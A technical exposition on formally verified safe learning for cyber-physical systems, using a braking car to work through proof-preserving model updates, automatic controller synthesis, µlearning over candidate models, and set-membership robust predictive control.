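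- script: implyR(1); loop(gap > v²/12, 1); onAll(master)

The new theorem is a special case of the old one, so it is also true. The number has to go into every place at once. Combining a guard for 6 with a braking action for 4 would repeat the mistake of the refitted car.

An automatic version of the update identifies which symbols are parameters and takes limits on their values from the starting conditions. The car's model assumes B > 0, so the update rejects 0 and −6 as values for B.

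Substituting a number for the symbol narrows the theorem from all brakes to brakes of exactly 6 m/s², so a car with any other brakes, even stronger ones, will set off the model monitor. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) instead keeps such symbols in the proof and fills in their values while the system runs. Another remedy is to allow for some error in the model itself.

#### Adding a disturbance

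Let the real acceleration differ from the commanded one by up to D. Before each stretch of motion, the environment picks any d between −D and D, and the speed equation becomes v′ = a + d. Fulton and Platzer use a noise term that stays constant within a control cycle and may change between cycles. The invariant is then gap > v²/(2(B − D)), as in the previous section, and the guard becomes

gap > vT + (A + D)T²/2 + (v + (A + D)T)²/(2(B − D))

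The model also needs a new assumption, D < B, because otherwise the disturbance could cancel the brakes altogether.

With B = 6 and D = 1, a car at 20 m/s needs 40 m to stop instead of 33.3 m. To accelerate (with A = 2 and T = 0.5, as before), it needs 10 + 0.375 + 46.2 = 56.6 m instead of 47.0 m. At 52 m, the car could therefore accelerate under the old proof but must brake under the new one. If the engineers had changed the equation but kept the old guard, a car 52 m from the obstacle could, in the worst case, have accelerated at 3 m/s² for half a second, then braked at 5 m/s² and hit the obstacle at 6.8 m/s (24 km/h).

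The central proof step survives in a slightly different form. Without a disturbance, the margin gap − v²/(2B) stays constant during braking. With one, the margin gap − v²/(2(B − D)) changes at the rate

−v + v(B − d)/(B − D) = v(D − d)/(B − D)

This is never negative, because d is at most D and the car doesn't reverse. The margin therefore stays the same in the worst case and grows in all other cases, so braking still preserves the invariant.

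Updates can also build on each other. For a cruise-control test, Fulton and Platzer first insert an unknown factor p into the equation for relative speed, so that v′ = p·a, and then replace p with specific values. If p = 2/3, a commanded deceleration of 6 m/s² produces a deceleration of only 4 m/s². The car also accelerates less than commanded, so this error differs from weak brakes alone.

#### Tightening a worst-case bound

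A disturbance makes the controller more cautious. The library also has an update that makes it less cautious, for models in which an engineer has replaced a complicated quantity with its worst-case value. The update replaces that value with a tighter bound, obtained by truncating a series expansion.

A car that approaches a long wall at an angle θ from the perpendicular closes on it at v·cos θ. Because cos θ ≤ 1, an engineer can treat the car as if it were driving straight at the wall, which requires 33.3 m at 20 m/s with B = 6. A tighter estimate uses the first three terms of the cosine's expansion, 1 − θ²/2 + θ⁴/24. For θ = 0.5 (about 29 degrees), these terms give 0.8776, and the required distance to the wall falls to 29.25 m.

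The guard's proof can't use the cosine itself, because quantifier elimination handles only polynomials. The polynomial that replaces it must be an upper bound on the cosine, or the computed distance could be too short. If the engineer had stopped after two terms, the bound would have been 0.875 and the distance 29.17 m, about 9 cm less than the car needs. The update rules this out by adding a step to each branch of the proof, where the polynomial must be shown to be an upper bound.

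#### Letting a static obstacle move

A perception system may take something for a fixed obstacle when it can in fact move. Fulton and Platzer propose a separate model for each possibility: the object stands still, moves in a straight line, or moves sinusoidally. In their example, an update gives a fixed point (x, y) a circular path:

x′ = −y, y′ = x

The paper prints y′ = −x, which is evidently a sign error. On a circle around the origin, x² + y² stays constant. Its rate of change, 2xx′ + 2yy′, is −2xy + 2xy = 0 for the equations above but −4xy for the printed ones. Under the printed equations, an obstacle starting at (1, 0), 1 m from the centre, would follow a hyperbola and be more than 100 m from the centre after five seconds.

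The new controller keeps the robot's position (a, b) away from the entire circle, not just the point as the old one did. This is simple and very cautious. If the circle has a radius of 3 m and the robot is 10 m from its centre, the controller treats the separation as 7 m even when the obstacle is on the far side, 13 m away. The robot can never cross the circle, but the proof doesn't depend on where on the circle the obstacle is or how fast it moves.

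The proof has to change because the solutions of these equations are sines and cosines. The update avoids them by using *differential cuts*, in which the prover first shows that a fact holds throughout the motion and then adds it to the assumptions for the remaining steps. Here the fact is that x² + y² keeps its initial value, which the calculation above proves without solving the equations. This cut would fail with the printed equations, so entering them into KeYmaera X would have revealed the error.

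#### Learning a model from data alone

Unlike the other four updates, which start from a verified model, *Learn Linear Dynamics* starts from recorded data and a safety property. It returns equations, a controller, a starting condition and a script that proves the result.

The update begins with an exhaustive search for differential equations that fit the data. Suppose that, in the data, a car slows from 20 to 18 m/s in half a second while covering 9.5 m. The equations gap′ = −v and v′ = −4 fit. The update then solves the equations and uses the solutions to compute when each action is safe. For this car, that gives the invariant gap > v²/8. The script splits the control program into a branch for each action and solves the equations on each branch.

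The method covers only those linear differential equations whose solutions belong to a decidable part of real arithmetic. This excludes even some simple physics, such as drag proportional to speed. The drag equation, v′ = −cv, is linear, but its solution is an exponential, so the search cannot return the equation however well it fits the data. Fulton and Platzer acknowledge that earlier work by Sadraddini and Belta on learning from data handles linear systems more generally, though without a computer-checked proof.

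The computation needed for exhaustive search also grows quickly with the number of variables. If the search tried five values for every coefficient and constant, a system of two variables would have 5⁶ = 15,625 candidates, and one of four variables would have 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion. The search also fits the model only to past data. If every recorded stop took place on a dry road, it returns a model of braking on dry roads, and the proof, though correct, applies only to that model.

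Chapter 9 of Fulton's doctoral thesis, *Verifiably Safe Autonomy for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018), describes the full mechanism of this update. Chapters 8 and 9 together discuss the whole library at greater length than the paper does.

### How much of the old proof survives

The braking car's proof is easy to update because its script names one invariant and leaves the rest to automatic search. On larger models the search needs guidance, which changes to the model can easily break. *Structured Proofs for Adversarial Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) compares Bellerophon with Kaisar, a language that combines model and proof in one file, and reports that a conceptually small change to a model can force many changes to a Bellerophon script. Some steps refer to facts by number, and the numbers shift when a new assumption is added. Other steps discard assumptions to keep the prover fast, but the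 proof may need those assumptions after the model changes.

Whether an update can reuse a proof depends heavily on what it changes. In Kaisar, adding an actuation disturbance to one robot model required changing two lines of the model and three lines of the proof, where the proof uses the bound on the disturbance. This is encouraging for the third update in the library, which makes the same kind of change. But replacing the same robot's timer-based controller with one that must reach a goal while avoiding obstacles affected almost every part of the model.

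The usage-aware calculus can find model changes that require no new proof. Suppose the starting condition is gap = 52 and v = 20, but the proof uses only gap > v²/(2B). The calculus then identifies a weaker starting condition under which the same proof holds.

Prebet and Platzer (2026), in *Refactoring-as-Propositions*, go further by writing the change itself as a statement to prove. They use differential refinement logic, an extension of dL in which a formula can also compare two programs, for instance by stating that every run of one is a run of the other. If the old program is safe and every run of the new one is also a run of the old, the new program is safe too, and nobody has to repeat the old proof. The method can prove some changes automatically and reduces others to a proof about the changed part alone. It also handles changes that introduce auxiliary variables.

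For the braking car, this would be enough for any update that narrows the model. A theorem that covers every B from 4 to 8 also covers B = 6. Adding a disturbance widens the model by allowing new motions, and the safety of those motions still needs a proof.

### Computing the controller automatically

When the equations change substantially, the old proof may not be worth saving, and someone must find a new invariant and new guards. *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) finds them automatically. An engineer writes the equations, the available actions and the safety property, and leaves blanks for the invariant and the guards. The first example is a train that must stop before the end of the track it has permission to use, and it has the same equations as the braking car.

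CESAR treats control as a game in which the controller picks an action each round and an opponent decides how long the motion lasts before the next round. The ideal invariant describes all the states from which the controller can stay safe forever, whatever the opponent does. A formula can express that set exactly, but the formula contains a loop, so an onboard computer would have to solve the game to evaluate it.

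CESAR therefore makes the game harder for the controller by making it repeat a single action forever. Braking again and again is the same as braking without interruption, so the loop reduces to one differential equation, and solving it gives gap > v²/(2B). CESAR's guards permit an action if the invariant still holds after one round of it. For acceleration, this gives the same condition derived by hand earlier.

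Taking options away from the controller can only shrink the set of states it can handle, so the result is always safe. For the train, this doesn't shrink the set at all, because if braking can't keep the train safe, the option to accelerate won't either. In other problems, the controller has to change actions along the way. In one benchmark, a robot that can move only left or down is in a corridor with a corner. If it starts in the downward arm, it can keep going down. If it starts in the other arm, it must go left and then turn down at the right moment, which works only if it cannot overshoot the opening between two control decisions. With speed V, cycle time T and a corridor 2R wide, the condition is VT < 2R. CESAR finds this condition by allowing the controller to change actions once, while another benchmark, a power station, needs two changes.

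Kabra and colleagues ran CESAR on eight benchmarks on a laptop. Synthesis took 14 to 49 seconds, and KeYmaera X then proved every result correct in 8 to 44 seconds. The team checked by hand that six of the eight solutions are optimal, meaning that no other solution covers more states or permits more actions. The other two problems, a parachute jump and a steered robot, have equations without usable solutions, so CESAR relies on invariants of the motion from a separate tool, and its answers may be stricter than necessary. Quantifier elimination limits the size of problem CESAR can handle. Simplifying formulas along the way cut the time for one benchmark from more than 20 minutes to 26 seconds.

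Kabra and colleagues name Justified Speculative Control as one use for such results. Their method also suits model updates because it keeps B as a symbol. A single run covers every car that differs only in its brakes, and engineers need to rerun CESAR only when the form of the equations changes. Shields computed numerically on a grid lack this advantage, since each extra parameter adds a dimension to the grid.

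CESAR handles only safety, which the cruise-control simulations showed can be of little use to a learner that keeps falling behind. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to goals the system must eventually reach, alone or combined with safety. The environment can now make its own choices, such as picking a disturbance. At each decision, the controller may take any action that leads to a state from which it is known to win. The team restricts the formulas so that a monitor can check this condition quickly. The method still depends on a procedure that proposes loop invariants, which it then checks.

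Large language models, programs trained to predict text, can also propose proof steps. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) describes a pipeline that uses them to prove theorems in KeYmaera X, and applies it to five case studies without adapting it to each one. KeYmaera X's core rejects any invalid proof step, but it cannot check whether the language model has written the right safety property.

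### Before the drive, and when a proof fails

Fulton and Platzer allow updates both at design time and at run time, but consider design time easier because computing a new model and a new proof is slow. CESAR needed 14 seconds for the train, and KeYmaera X needed another 9 to check the result. A car at 20 m/s covers 460 m in those 23 seconds. Substituting a number into a finished theorem is much quicker and may be practical on the road.

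The 2018 paper suggests preparing in advance by applying every available update to every available model, then doing the same to the results, for a fixed number of rounds. The designers then don't have to write down the accurate model themselves, only a starting model that some sequence of updates turns into it. However, each new model needs its own proof, and the number of models grows fast. From one starting model, five updates with one possible result each give up to 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 new models in three rounds. An update that instantiates a parameter has as many results as there are values to try.

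Some of those proofs will fail. The new controller may be unsafe, as in the refitted car. It may also be safe, but the script may supply an invariant that is too weak or refer to an assumption by a number that has changed. The search may also run out of time. KeYmaera X reports which goals remain open, and an engineer can often find a counterexample in those goals, like the car at 34 m.

None of these failures is evidence that the equations are wrong. If D exceeds B, no controller can guarantee that the car will stop, but the road may still be that slippery. An engineer who discards every model without a proof will tend to discard those that describe the most dangerous conditions, and the car may then meet conditions that none of its remaining models describes. In that case, Fulton and Platzer would let the system use an unverified model that gives reasonable behaviour, but only after observations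 have ruled out every verified one.

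## Acting safely under several candidate models and discarding the refuted ones

A car with several verified models has to start driving before observations show which one is accurate. The models it starts with are its *candidate models*, and those that no observation has yet refuted are its *feasible models*. Fulton and Platzer's *model update learning* (µlearning) is reinforcement learning restricted to actions that are safe under every feasible model. Once an observation refutes a model, that model's restrictions no longer apply, so the car can choose from more actions as it gathers evidence.

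### The algorithm

Designers prepare the candidates in advance, usually with model updates, and each candidate has its own safety proof, controller monitor and model monitor. The algorithm takes this finite set of models, a set of actions, a starting state, and any reinforcement learner that can choose an action from a list and learn from the result. It then repeats five steps until the episode ends:

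1. Run each feasible model's model monitor on the previous state, the last action and the current state, and discard every model whose monitor fails. The first round skips this step because the car has not done anything yet.
2. List the actions that pass the controller monitors of *all* remaining models.
3. Let the learner choose an action from the list.
4. Carry out the action and observe the new state and the reward.
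5. Give the result to the learner.

In step 2, the algorithm joins the controller monitors with "and", and Platzer credits this conjunction with keeping the learner safe. The reward doesn't affect the conjunction, so acceleration stays off the list as long as one feasible model makes it unsafe, however large the reward for accelerating.

In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer describe µlearning as an outer loop around Justified Speculative Control (JSC), their method for a single model. After an alarm, JSC drops every restriction on the learner, whereas µlearning keeps the restrictions from the remaining models.

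### One round with the braking car

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 52 m from the obstacle, and has three candidate models, with B = 4, B = 6 and B = 8 m/s². The programs from the earlier sections express braking as a := −B, which means a := −4 in one model and a := −6 in another, so no single braking action would pass all three controller monitors. The programs must be changed so that the models share one command, "brake", and differ only in the equations that describe its effect. Fulton and Platzer's cruise-control model already has this form, with the equation v′ = p·a, where the command a is the same in every candidate and only the factor p varies.

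In the first round, all three models are feasible. Acceleration is unsafe under B = 4, where it would need a gap of 65.4 m, but braking is safe under all three models. Braking is therefore the only entry on the list, so the car brakes.

After half a second, the car measures a speed of 17 m/s and a gap of 42.75 m. The model with B = 4 predicted 18 m/s and 42.5 m, and the model with B = 8 predicted 16 m/s and 43 m. Both monitors fail, and only B = 6 survives. Under this model, accelerating now requires

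8.5 + 0.25 + 18²/12 = 35.75 m

so the car may accelerate. Had B = 4 still been feasible, accelerating would have required 8.5 + 0.25 + 18²/8 = 49.25 m, and the car would have had to go on braking.

The same round also works out safely if the brakes are weaker or stronger:

| Real B (m/s²) | Speed and gap after 0.5 s | Model left | Gap needed to accelerate | Next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18 m/s, 42.5 m | B = 4 | 54.4 m | must brake |
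| 6 | 17 m/s, 42.75 m | B = 6 | 35.75 m | may accelerate |
| 8 | 16 m/s, 43 m | B = 8 | 26.3 m | may accelerate |

With B = 4, the car keeps braking and stops with 2 m to spare. In that case, acting on the best guess of B = 6 led to a crash, and JSC would have let the learner accelerate. In the other two cases, µlearning loses half a second of acceleration, while a controller that assumed the worst would have kept braking.

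The car must also measure how much time has passed, because the controller may run at any moment within T. A drop of 3 m/s fits only B = 6 if it took 0.5 seconds, but fits B = 8 if it took 0.375 seconds. Fulton and Platzer therefore state their safety theorem for *time-aware* models, whose equations include a clock that the controller resets at each step.

### Why the car stays safe

Fulton and Platzer prove that if the candidate set contains an accurate model, every state that µlearning reaches is safe. The proof is by induction on the number of rounds.

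Suppose the accurate model is still feasible and the drive so far is a run of that model. The next action has passed the controller monitor of every feasible model, including the accurate one, so the accurate model's controller could have chosen it. Because the model is accurate, it allows whatever the environment does in response. The drive is therefore still a run of the accurate model after this round, and it is safe because that model's safety proof covers all its runs. The accurate model's monitor also accepts the round, so the model stays feasible and the same argument applies to the next round.

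This argument holds whatever the wrong models predict, because they can only remove actions from the list, and removing actions cannot make the remaining ones unsafe. The car also never needs to find out which model is accurate.

Unlike this proof, the published one carries forward from each round to the next only the facts that the current state is safe and the accurate model is feasible. These facts are not enough, because a car at 20 m/s, 10 m from the obstacle, is in a safe state as it has not hit anything, but it can no longer avoid the crash. The induction has to carry forward the whole run, and the run has to begin in a state that satisfies the accurate model's starting condition, which the paper's definition of an accurate model omits. The fix is easy, but the designers don't know which candidate is accurate, so the car should start in a state that satisfies the starting conditions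 of all of them. At 20 m/s, the car satisfies them from 52 m away but would not from 45 m, because with B = 4 it needs 50 m to stop.

### An accurate model in a finite set

The theorem assumes that at least one candidate model is right, although, as Platzer notes, the designers may be unsure which. It therefore gives no guarantee for a car whose real braking strength is 5 m/s² if the candidates are 4, 6 and 8 m/s².

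The set must also be finite. If B could be any number between 4 and 8, step 2 would have to check infinitely many controller monitors. Fulton and Platzer acknowledge that the test cannot be done in general without further assumptions about the parameters, and they suggest either choosing a list of values or adding a procedure that identifies the parameter.

Adding one broad candidate that allows any B from 4 to 8 would close the gaps in such a list. This candidate is accurate for every car in that range, so the safety theorem applies. For the same reason, observations of such a car will never refute it. While it remains feasible, the car may do only what is safe with B = 4, so refuting the narrower candidates gains nothing. The method needs candidates that are broad enough to include the truth and narrow enough for observations to refute the wrong ones.

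### An action that is safe under every model

µlearning also needs at least one action on the list in step 2. Fulton and Platzer include this in their definition of a µlearning process, so they assume it and don't derive it from the safety proofs.

Even with only one model, these safety proofs don't guarantee that the controller always has an action available. If every test in a controller fails, the program has no runs, so a statement about what is true "after every run" is trivially true. A controller that could only accelerate, and only after passing its test, would have a valid safety proof but no available action in front of an obstacle. Designers avoid this by including an action, such as braking, that remains possible and safe whenever the invariant holds.

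Suppose every candidate model has a safe action. Each feasible model's monitor has accepted the whole drive so far, so the drive is a run of that model. That model's invariant therefore still holds and it still has a safe action, but different models may have different safe actions.

For example, suppose a car that can brake at B = 6 m/s² is travelling at 20 m/s, 30 m behind a cyclist in the middle of the road. The car needs 33.3 m to stop. In one candidate model, the cyclist turns left and stops, so the car must steer right. In the other, the cyclist turns right and stops, so the car must steer left. Neither action passes both controller monitors, so the list is empty. This can happen even if both proofs are correct, because each proof allows the car to get closer than its stopping distance on the assumption that it can steer to one particular side.

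The learner then has nothing to choose from, and the theorem no longer applies. The algorithm has no rule for this case. A designer could add one, such as braking as hard as possible, but would have no proof that it works.

The braking car cannot run into this problem, because any braking manoeuvre that stops the car in time with B = 4 also does so with B = 6 and B = 8. Braking therefore remains allowed as long as the strictest feasible model's invariant holds. For other systems, an engineer could use quantifier elimination to check the assumption in advance. For each group of candidates that might be feasible together, the check would have to show that in every state satisfying all their invariants, some action passes all their controller monitors. The number of groups to check grows from seven with three candidates to more than a million with twenty.

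### A monitor that never rejects the accurate model

The proof of the 2019 theorem relies on the accurate model's monitor accepting every real response. But Fulton and Platzer's definition of a model monitor requires only that the model allow every change of state the monitor accepts. The proof uses the converse, that the monitor accepts every change the model allows. This holds for exact monitors but not for conservative ones, so the theorem needs exactness as an additional assumption.

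In JSC, the restrictions return after a false alarm as soon as the monitor passes again. A false alarm has a permanent effect in µlearning, because the algorithm never restores a discarded model. If the real B is 4 and a false alarm removes that candidate while B = 6 is still feasible, the car may accelerate at 52 m and crash.

The theorem also assumes that the car measures its state exactly. If a real speedometer shows 17.1 m/s instead of 17, the equations as written refute all three candidates at once. The remedy is to build the sensor's error into the monitors, as Mitsch and Platzer do, but then a single round tells the car less. Suppose each speed reading may be off by up to Δ, so the measured drop in speed may be off by 2Δ. With B = 6, the car measures a drop of at least 3 − 2Δ after half a second of braking, while the monitor for B = 4 accepts any drop up to 2 + 2Δ. If the car judges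 by speed alone, one round is certain to refute B = 4 only if

3 − 2Δ > 2 + 2Δ

which means that Δ must be below 0.25 m/s. With a poorer sensor, the accurate model still stays in the set, but so may B = 4, and the car then has to go on braking.

### Choosing actions that refute models

At 52 m, the only action the braking car may take happens to reveal B as well. In the cruise-control task, by contrast, the follower can brake, accelerate or hold its relative speed. If it holds, a is zero, so p·a is zero for every p. A follower that keeps holding its relative speed therefore never refutes any value of p, and the strictest candidate continues to restrict it. Fulton and Platzer concede in *Safe AI for CPS* that having to satisfy every model at once is often restrictive.

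The algorithm therefore adds *active experimentation*, in which the learner sometimes picks an action because it will refute a model. Each model gets an extra function that predicts the next state from the current state, an action and a duration. The *elimination rate*, er, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how often the algorithm requires such an experiment. It resembles the exploration rate in ordinary reinforcement learning, which sets how often a learner tries an action other than the one it currently rates highest.

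The car cannot determine in advance which model an experiment will refute, since that depends on the real environment. But if two models predict different next states, at most one can be right. At 20 m/s, half a second of braking leads to 18, 17 or 16 m/s under the three candidates, so braking will refute at least two of them. Accelerating leads to 21 m/s under all three, so it would refute none. With models that include a disturbance, each prediction is a range of states, and the experiment is certain to refute a model only if two of these ranges don't overlap.

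An experiment has to pass the controller monitors like any other action, so experimenting doesn't weaken the safety guarantee. This requirement also limits what the system can learn. Suppose a delivery robot's shortest route crosses a footbridge, and one of its candidate models predicts that the bridge will collapse under the robot's weight. Only crossing the bridge would refute this model, but the model's controller monitor blocks the crossing. The robot will take a longer route on every trip, even if the bridge is sound. A pessimistic model can therefore remain feasible indefinitely if its monitor blocks every action that could refute it.

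### When the set shrinks to the accurate model

Fulton and Platzer prove two theorems about which models remain in the set. The first, which restates part of the safety argument, is that the accurate model always stays feasible. The second is that if *every* state offers an action that is safe under all models and distinguishes a wrong model m from the accurate one, the probability that the car has discarded m tends to 1. If this condition holds for every wrong model, the set shrinks to the accurate model alone with probability 1.

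Suppose m is still feasible. Then a suitable experiment exists in the current state, so this round has a chance of er of removing some model from the set, though perhaps not m. The set is finite and cannot shrink forever, so m must eventually be discarded.

The argument also gives an estimate of the time this takes. With k wrong models, the car needs at most k/er rounds on average. The probability that it still has a wrong model after n rounds is at most

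Σ C(n, j) · erʲ · (1 − er)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from 0 to k − 1

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j rounds out of n. For two wrong models and er = 0.1, the average is at most 20 rounds, or 10 seconds with half-second rounds, and the bound after 50 rounds is 3.4%. The published proof omits the factor C(n, j), which would give 0.6%. Both sums tend to zero, so the theorem is still true, but anyone who used the printed formula to plan a test drive would make it too short.

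The condition on every state is demanding, and even the braking car fails to meet it. Once the car has stopped, braking changes nothing, and accelerating from standstill looks the same under all three candidates. No action in that state reveals B, so the theorem doesn't apply, even though half a second of braking at speed is enough to identify B. It would be enough to require that the car keep returning to states where some action reveals B, which is a weaker condition.

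### A counterexample to one-step experiments

Without some such condition, the set may never shrink to the accurate model, even if the system runs an experiment whenever one is available. Fulton and Platzer demonstrate this with a very small system:

ctrl: (?(t = 0); x := 1) ∪ (x := 0)

plant: {x′ = F, t′ = 1}

Initially x is at least 0, and the safety property requires that it stay so.

The controller sets x to 1 or 0, and x then changes at rate F. The clock t starts at zero and never resets, so the controller can choose x := 1 only at the very beginning. The three candidates are F = 0, F = 5 and F = x. In the first, x stays constant. In the second, it grows steadily, and in the third it grows in proportion to its own size. After one second, they predict these values of x:

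| Choice at the start | F = 0 | F = 5 | F = x |
|---|---|---|---|
| x := 1 | 1 | 6 | 2.72 |
| x := 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Suppose F = 0 is accurate. If the controller chooses x := 1, one second is enough to refute both wrong models. If it chooses x := 0, only F = 5 is refuted. Under F = x, x grows in proportion to its size, so it stays at zero if it starts there, and F = 0 and F = x agree from then on. Choosing x := 1 would distinguish them, but that choice is no longer available.

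Choosing x := 0 still satisfies Fulton and Platzer's definition of *locally active experimentation*, which requires only that the set of candidate models shrink whenever a safe experiment exists. The choice reduces the set from three models to two, after which it never shrinks again. This doesn't contradict the convergence theorem, because no action available in any later state can distinguish the two remaining models.

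The leftover model does no harm in this system, since x never becomes negative under any of the three. In a larger system, a leftover model could block useful actions for the rest of the run. A learner could solve this case by preferring the experiment that separates the most pairs of models. Here, x := 1 separates all three pairs, while x := 0 separates only two. That rule is not enough in general, because the experiment that looks best now may put the system in a state where a better one is no longer possible. To avoid this, the learner would have to plan several rounds ahead.

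### Cruise control with an unknown factor

Fulton and Platzer (2019) tested µlearning on simulated cruise control with the unknown factor p. The simulation drew a new error at random for each of 1,000 training episodes of at most 100 steps, and kept it fixed during the episode. Because the factor could change between episodes, each episode had to start with all the candidate models. Otherwise, the follower might already have discarded the right one.

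µlearning never crashed. It avoided 204 crashes that JSC had in the same number of episodes, or about one for every five episodes. It also earned substantially more reward, which the paper shows as a graph without giving figures.

JSC did much worse here than in the 2018 experiments, where its policies crashed from only a few of thousands of initial states at the lowest fault rate. The two counts are not directly comparable, since the 2018 figures describe finished policies and the 204 crashes happened during training. The type of error probably matters too. In the earlier test, a fault occurred at 5% of the steps and the model was right at the others, whereas an error in p affects every step at which the follower brakes or accelerates. JSC's model monitor then fails repeatedly, and each failure lets the learner choose from all actions.

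The comparison favours µlearning because its candidates included the right value of p, while JSC had one model that was usually wrong. The result shows that knowing the possible errors helps a great deal, which is worth confirming but not surprising. It provides less evidence about the benefit of discarding models, because a controller that assumed the worst value of p throughout would also have avoided every crash. Comparing that controller's reward with µlearning's would show how much reward the refutations added, but Fulton and Platzer compare µlearning only with JSC. They also don't report which values of p they used, how many candidates there were or what elimination rate they chose, so another team could not repeat the test exactly.

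The theorem predicts no crashes when the accurate model is in the set, and the experimenters had put it there, so the absence of crashes mainly shows that the program worked as intended. That check is still useful because the proofs don't cover the program that was tested. Fulton and Platzer had translated the monitors by hand from ModelPlex's C code into Python, and a mistake in the translation could have let an unsafe action through. They also replaced the continuous motion with a discretised version, which they describe as conservative. They point to VeriPhy, the chain of proofs from model to machine code, as a way to remove both sources of doubt, but they didn't use it for these tests.

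### Restoring the models between subtasks

µlearning discards models for good. This is appropriate for the strength of a car's brakes if it stays constant during the drive, but not for other road users, because what the car learns about one driver tells it little about the next. Fulton and Platzer extend the method to *hierarchical reinforcement learning*, in which a system divides a long task into subtasks and learns each one. Whenever the car completes a subtask, their variant restores the entire original set of models.

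In their simulation, the car first crosses an intersection with another car in it and then has to avoid a pedestrian near a crosswalk. The car considers two models. In one, the pedestrian stays on the sidewalk indefinitely, and in the other, the pedestrian steps into the crosswalk at some point between its two edges. If the pedestrian steps into the road, the car can discard the sidewalk model at once. If the pedestrian keeps walking along the sidewalk, the car must be ready to stop until the pedestrian has passed the far edge of the crosswalk, because only then can it discard the crosswalk model.

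Restoring the models is safe as long as every state in which a subtask may end is a safe starting state for every subtask that can follow. Otherwise, the car could begin the next subtask in a position that the subtask's proof doesn't cover. Suppose the car leaves the intersection at 15 m/s, 25 m before the crosswalk. With B = 6 it needs 18.75 m to stop, so it can stop in time, but with B = 4 it would need 28.1 m. If restoring the set brings back B = 4, the handover violates the condition, even if the car refuted that model when it braked for the intersection. The designers would have to make the car leave the intersection more slowly.

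Fulton and Platzer report no crash counts or rewards for this task. They present it to show that safe hierarchical learning needs only µlearning and a safe way to restore the models. Their variant restores every model, so at each new subtask the car also loses what it has learned about its own brakes. Designers could instead restore only the models of other road users and keep the evidence about B, but this would be safe only if the brakes and the road surface stayed the same between subtasks.

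## Narrowing a continuous range of models with bounded errors

A short list of values for B can miss the true one, while a single candidate that allows every value from 4 to 8 m/s² means the car must always assume the weakest brakes. Engineers can avoid both problems with *set-membership learning*, which starts with the whole range and uses each measurement to rule out the values that contradict it. This requires a hard limit on the measurement error.

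### Cutting the range

Let θ stand for the unknown numbers in the model and Θ for the set of values that are still possible. Each new measurement changes the set to

Θ_new = Θ ∩ {θ : |measurement − prediction(θ)| ≤ w}

where w is the largest possible error and ∩ means that a value must belong to both sets. Every θ in Θ is a feasible model in the earlier sense, and the condition in braces is a model monitor applied to all of them at once.

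The set can only shrink, because each update keeps only values already in Θ. The true value's prediction differs from each measurement only by the measurement error, which is at most w, so no measurement ever removes it, just as the accurate model is never removed in µlearning. But if a single error exceeds w, the true value may be removed, and no later measurement can restore it.

Suppose the braking car starts at exactly 20 m/s, 52 m from the obstacle, and B may be anything from 4 to 8 m/s². If B is 4, the car would need 65.4 m to stop if it accelerated first, so it brakes. After half a second its speedometer shows 17 m/s, with an error of at most 0.6 m/s, so the speed has dropped by between 2.4 and 3.6 m/s. Since the drop is 0.5·B, B lies between 4.8 and 7.2 m/s².

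To decide whether it may now accelerate, the car doesn't have to check infinitely many values, because weaker brakes are always worse here. It needs to check only B = 4.8. With that value it has covered 9.4 m, which leaves a gap of 42.6 m. If the car takes its speed to be 17 m/s, accelerating requires

8.5 + 0.25 + 18²/9.6 = 42.5 m

and the car may accelerate with 10 cm to spare. But if B really is 4.8, the car has lost only 2.4 m/s and is still moving at 17.6 m/s. Accelerating then requires

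8.8 + 0.25 + 18.6²/9.6 = 45.1 m

A car that accelerated anyway would hit the obstacle at about 4.9 m/s (18 km/h). The first calculation allowed for the speedometer's error when narrowing B but then treated the speed as exact. The two uncertainties make each other worse, because a car with weak brakes is also going faster than its driver would expect.

So the car brakes for another half second. Suppose B is 6 and the speedometer then shows 14 m/s. The speed has dropped by 6.0 m/s over one second, again to within 0.6, which narrows B to between 5.4 and 6.6. If B is 5.4, the car is moving at 14.6 m/s with 34.7 m left, and accelerating needs only 30.1 m. A controller that still assumed B = 4 would need 38.0 m at the same speed, so it would have to keep braking.

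### Planning ahead with a shrinking set

For most systems, no single value of θ is the worst in every situation. *Model predictive control* (MPC) can handle such systems. At each step, the controller uses a model to plan a sequence of actions over a limited horizon, carries out only the first action, measures the new state and plans again. In robust MPC, the plan must keep the system within its limits under every possible disturbance. *Robust MPC for Uncertain Linear Systems* (2025) notes that such controllers handle disturbances well but can become overly cautious when the uncertainty is a constant, unknown number. Past data contain information about that number, but a purely robust controller doesn't use it.

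Lorenzen, Cannon and Allgöwer (2019), in *Robust MPC with recursive model update*, add set-membership learning to robust predictive control. Their model has the form

x_next = M(θ)·x + N(θ)·u + w

where x is the state, u the action and w a disturbance. They assume that:

- the entries of the matrices M and N depend linearly on θ, apart from a constant part;
- θ is constant and lies in a known, bounded set;
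- the disturbance lies in a known, bounded set;
- the controller measures the state exactly;
- the limits on states and actions are linear inequalities.

They also need one fixed feedback rule that stabilises the system for *every* θ in the initial set, and a region of states in which that rule keeps within the limits. Lorenzen and colleagues admit that this is restrictive by the standards of classical adaptive control, but consider it generally unavoidable for a controller that must guarantee the state stays within limits.

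In each round, the controller computes the disturbance that each θ would need to explain the latest measurement, and discards every θ that would need an impossible one. It then plans a *tube*, a sequence of sets that enclose all the states the system could reach under the remaining values of θ and all possible disturbances. The whole tube must lie within the limits.

This check covers infinitely many models, which µlearning could not do in general. It is possible here because the remaining values of θ form a polytope, a shape with flat faces, and each constraint on the next slice of the tube is linear in θ. The controller has to show that a linear function stays below some limit everywhere in the polytope. By linear programming duality, this is true exactly when one can multiply the inequalities that define the polytope by non-negative numbers and add them up to obtain the limit. The computer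 searches for those numbers and the plan together in one standard optimisation problem.

Each measurement can add new faces to the polytope, so the description of Θ could grow without end. Lorenzen and colleagues therefore fix the directions of the faces in advance and only move them inwards. The resulting set may be larger than necessary, but it still contains the true value and never grows. *Linear robust adaptive model predictive control* (2019) simplifies the set further to a hypercube, fitted around the values consistent with a moving window of recent measurements. Fitting the hypercube takes little computing time compared with the planning.

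#### Why a safe plan always remains

The main theorem states that if the controller can find a plan at the start, it can find one at every later step. The true θ also stays in the set, and the states and actions always remain within their limits.

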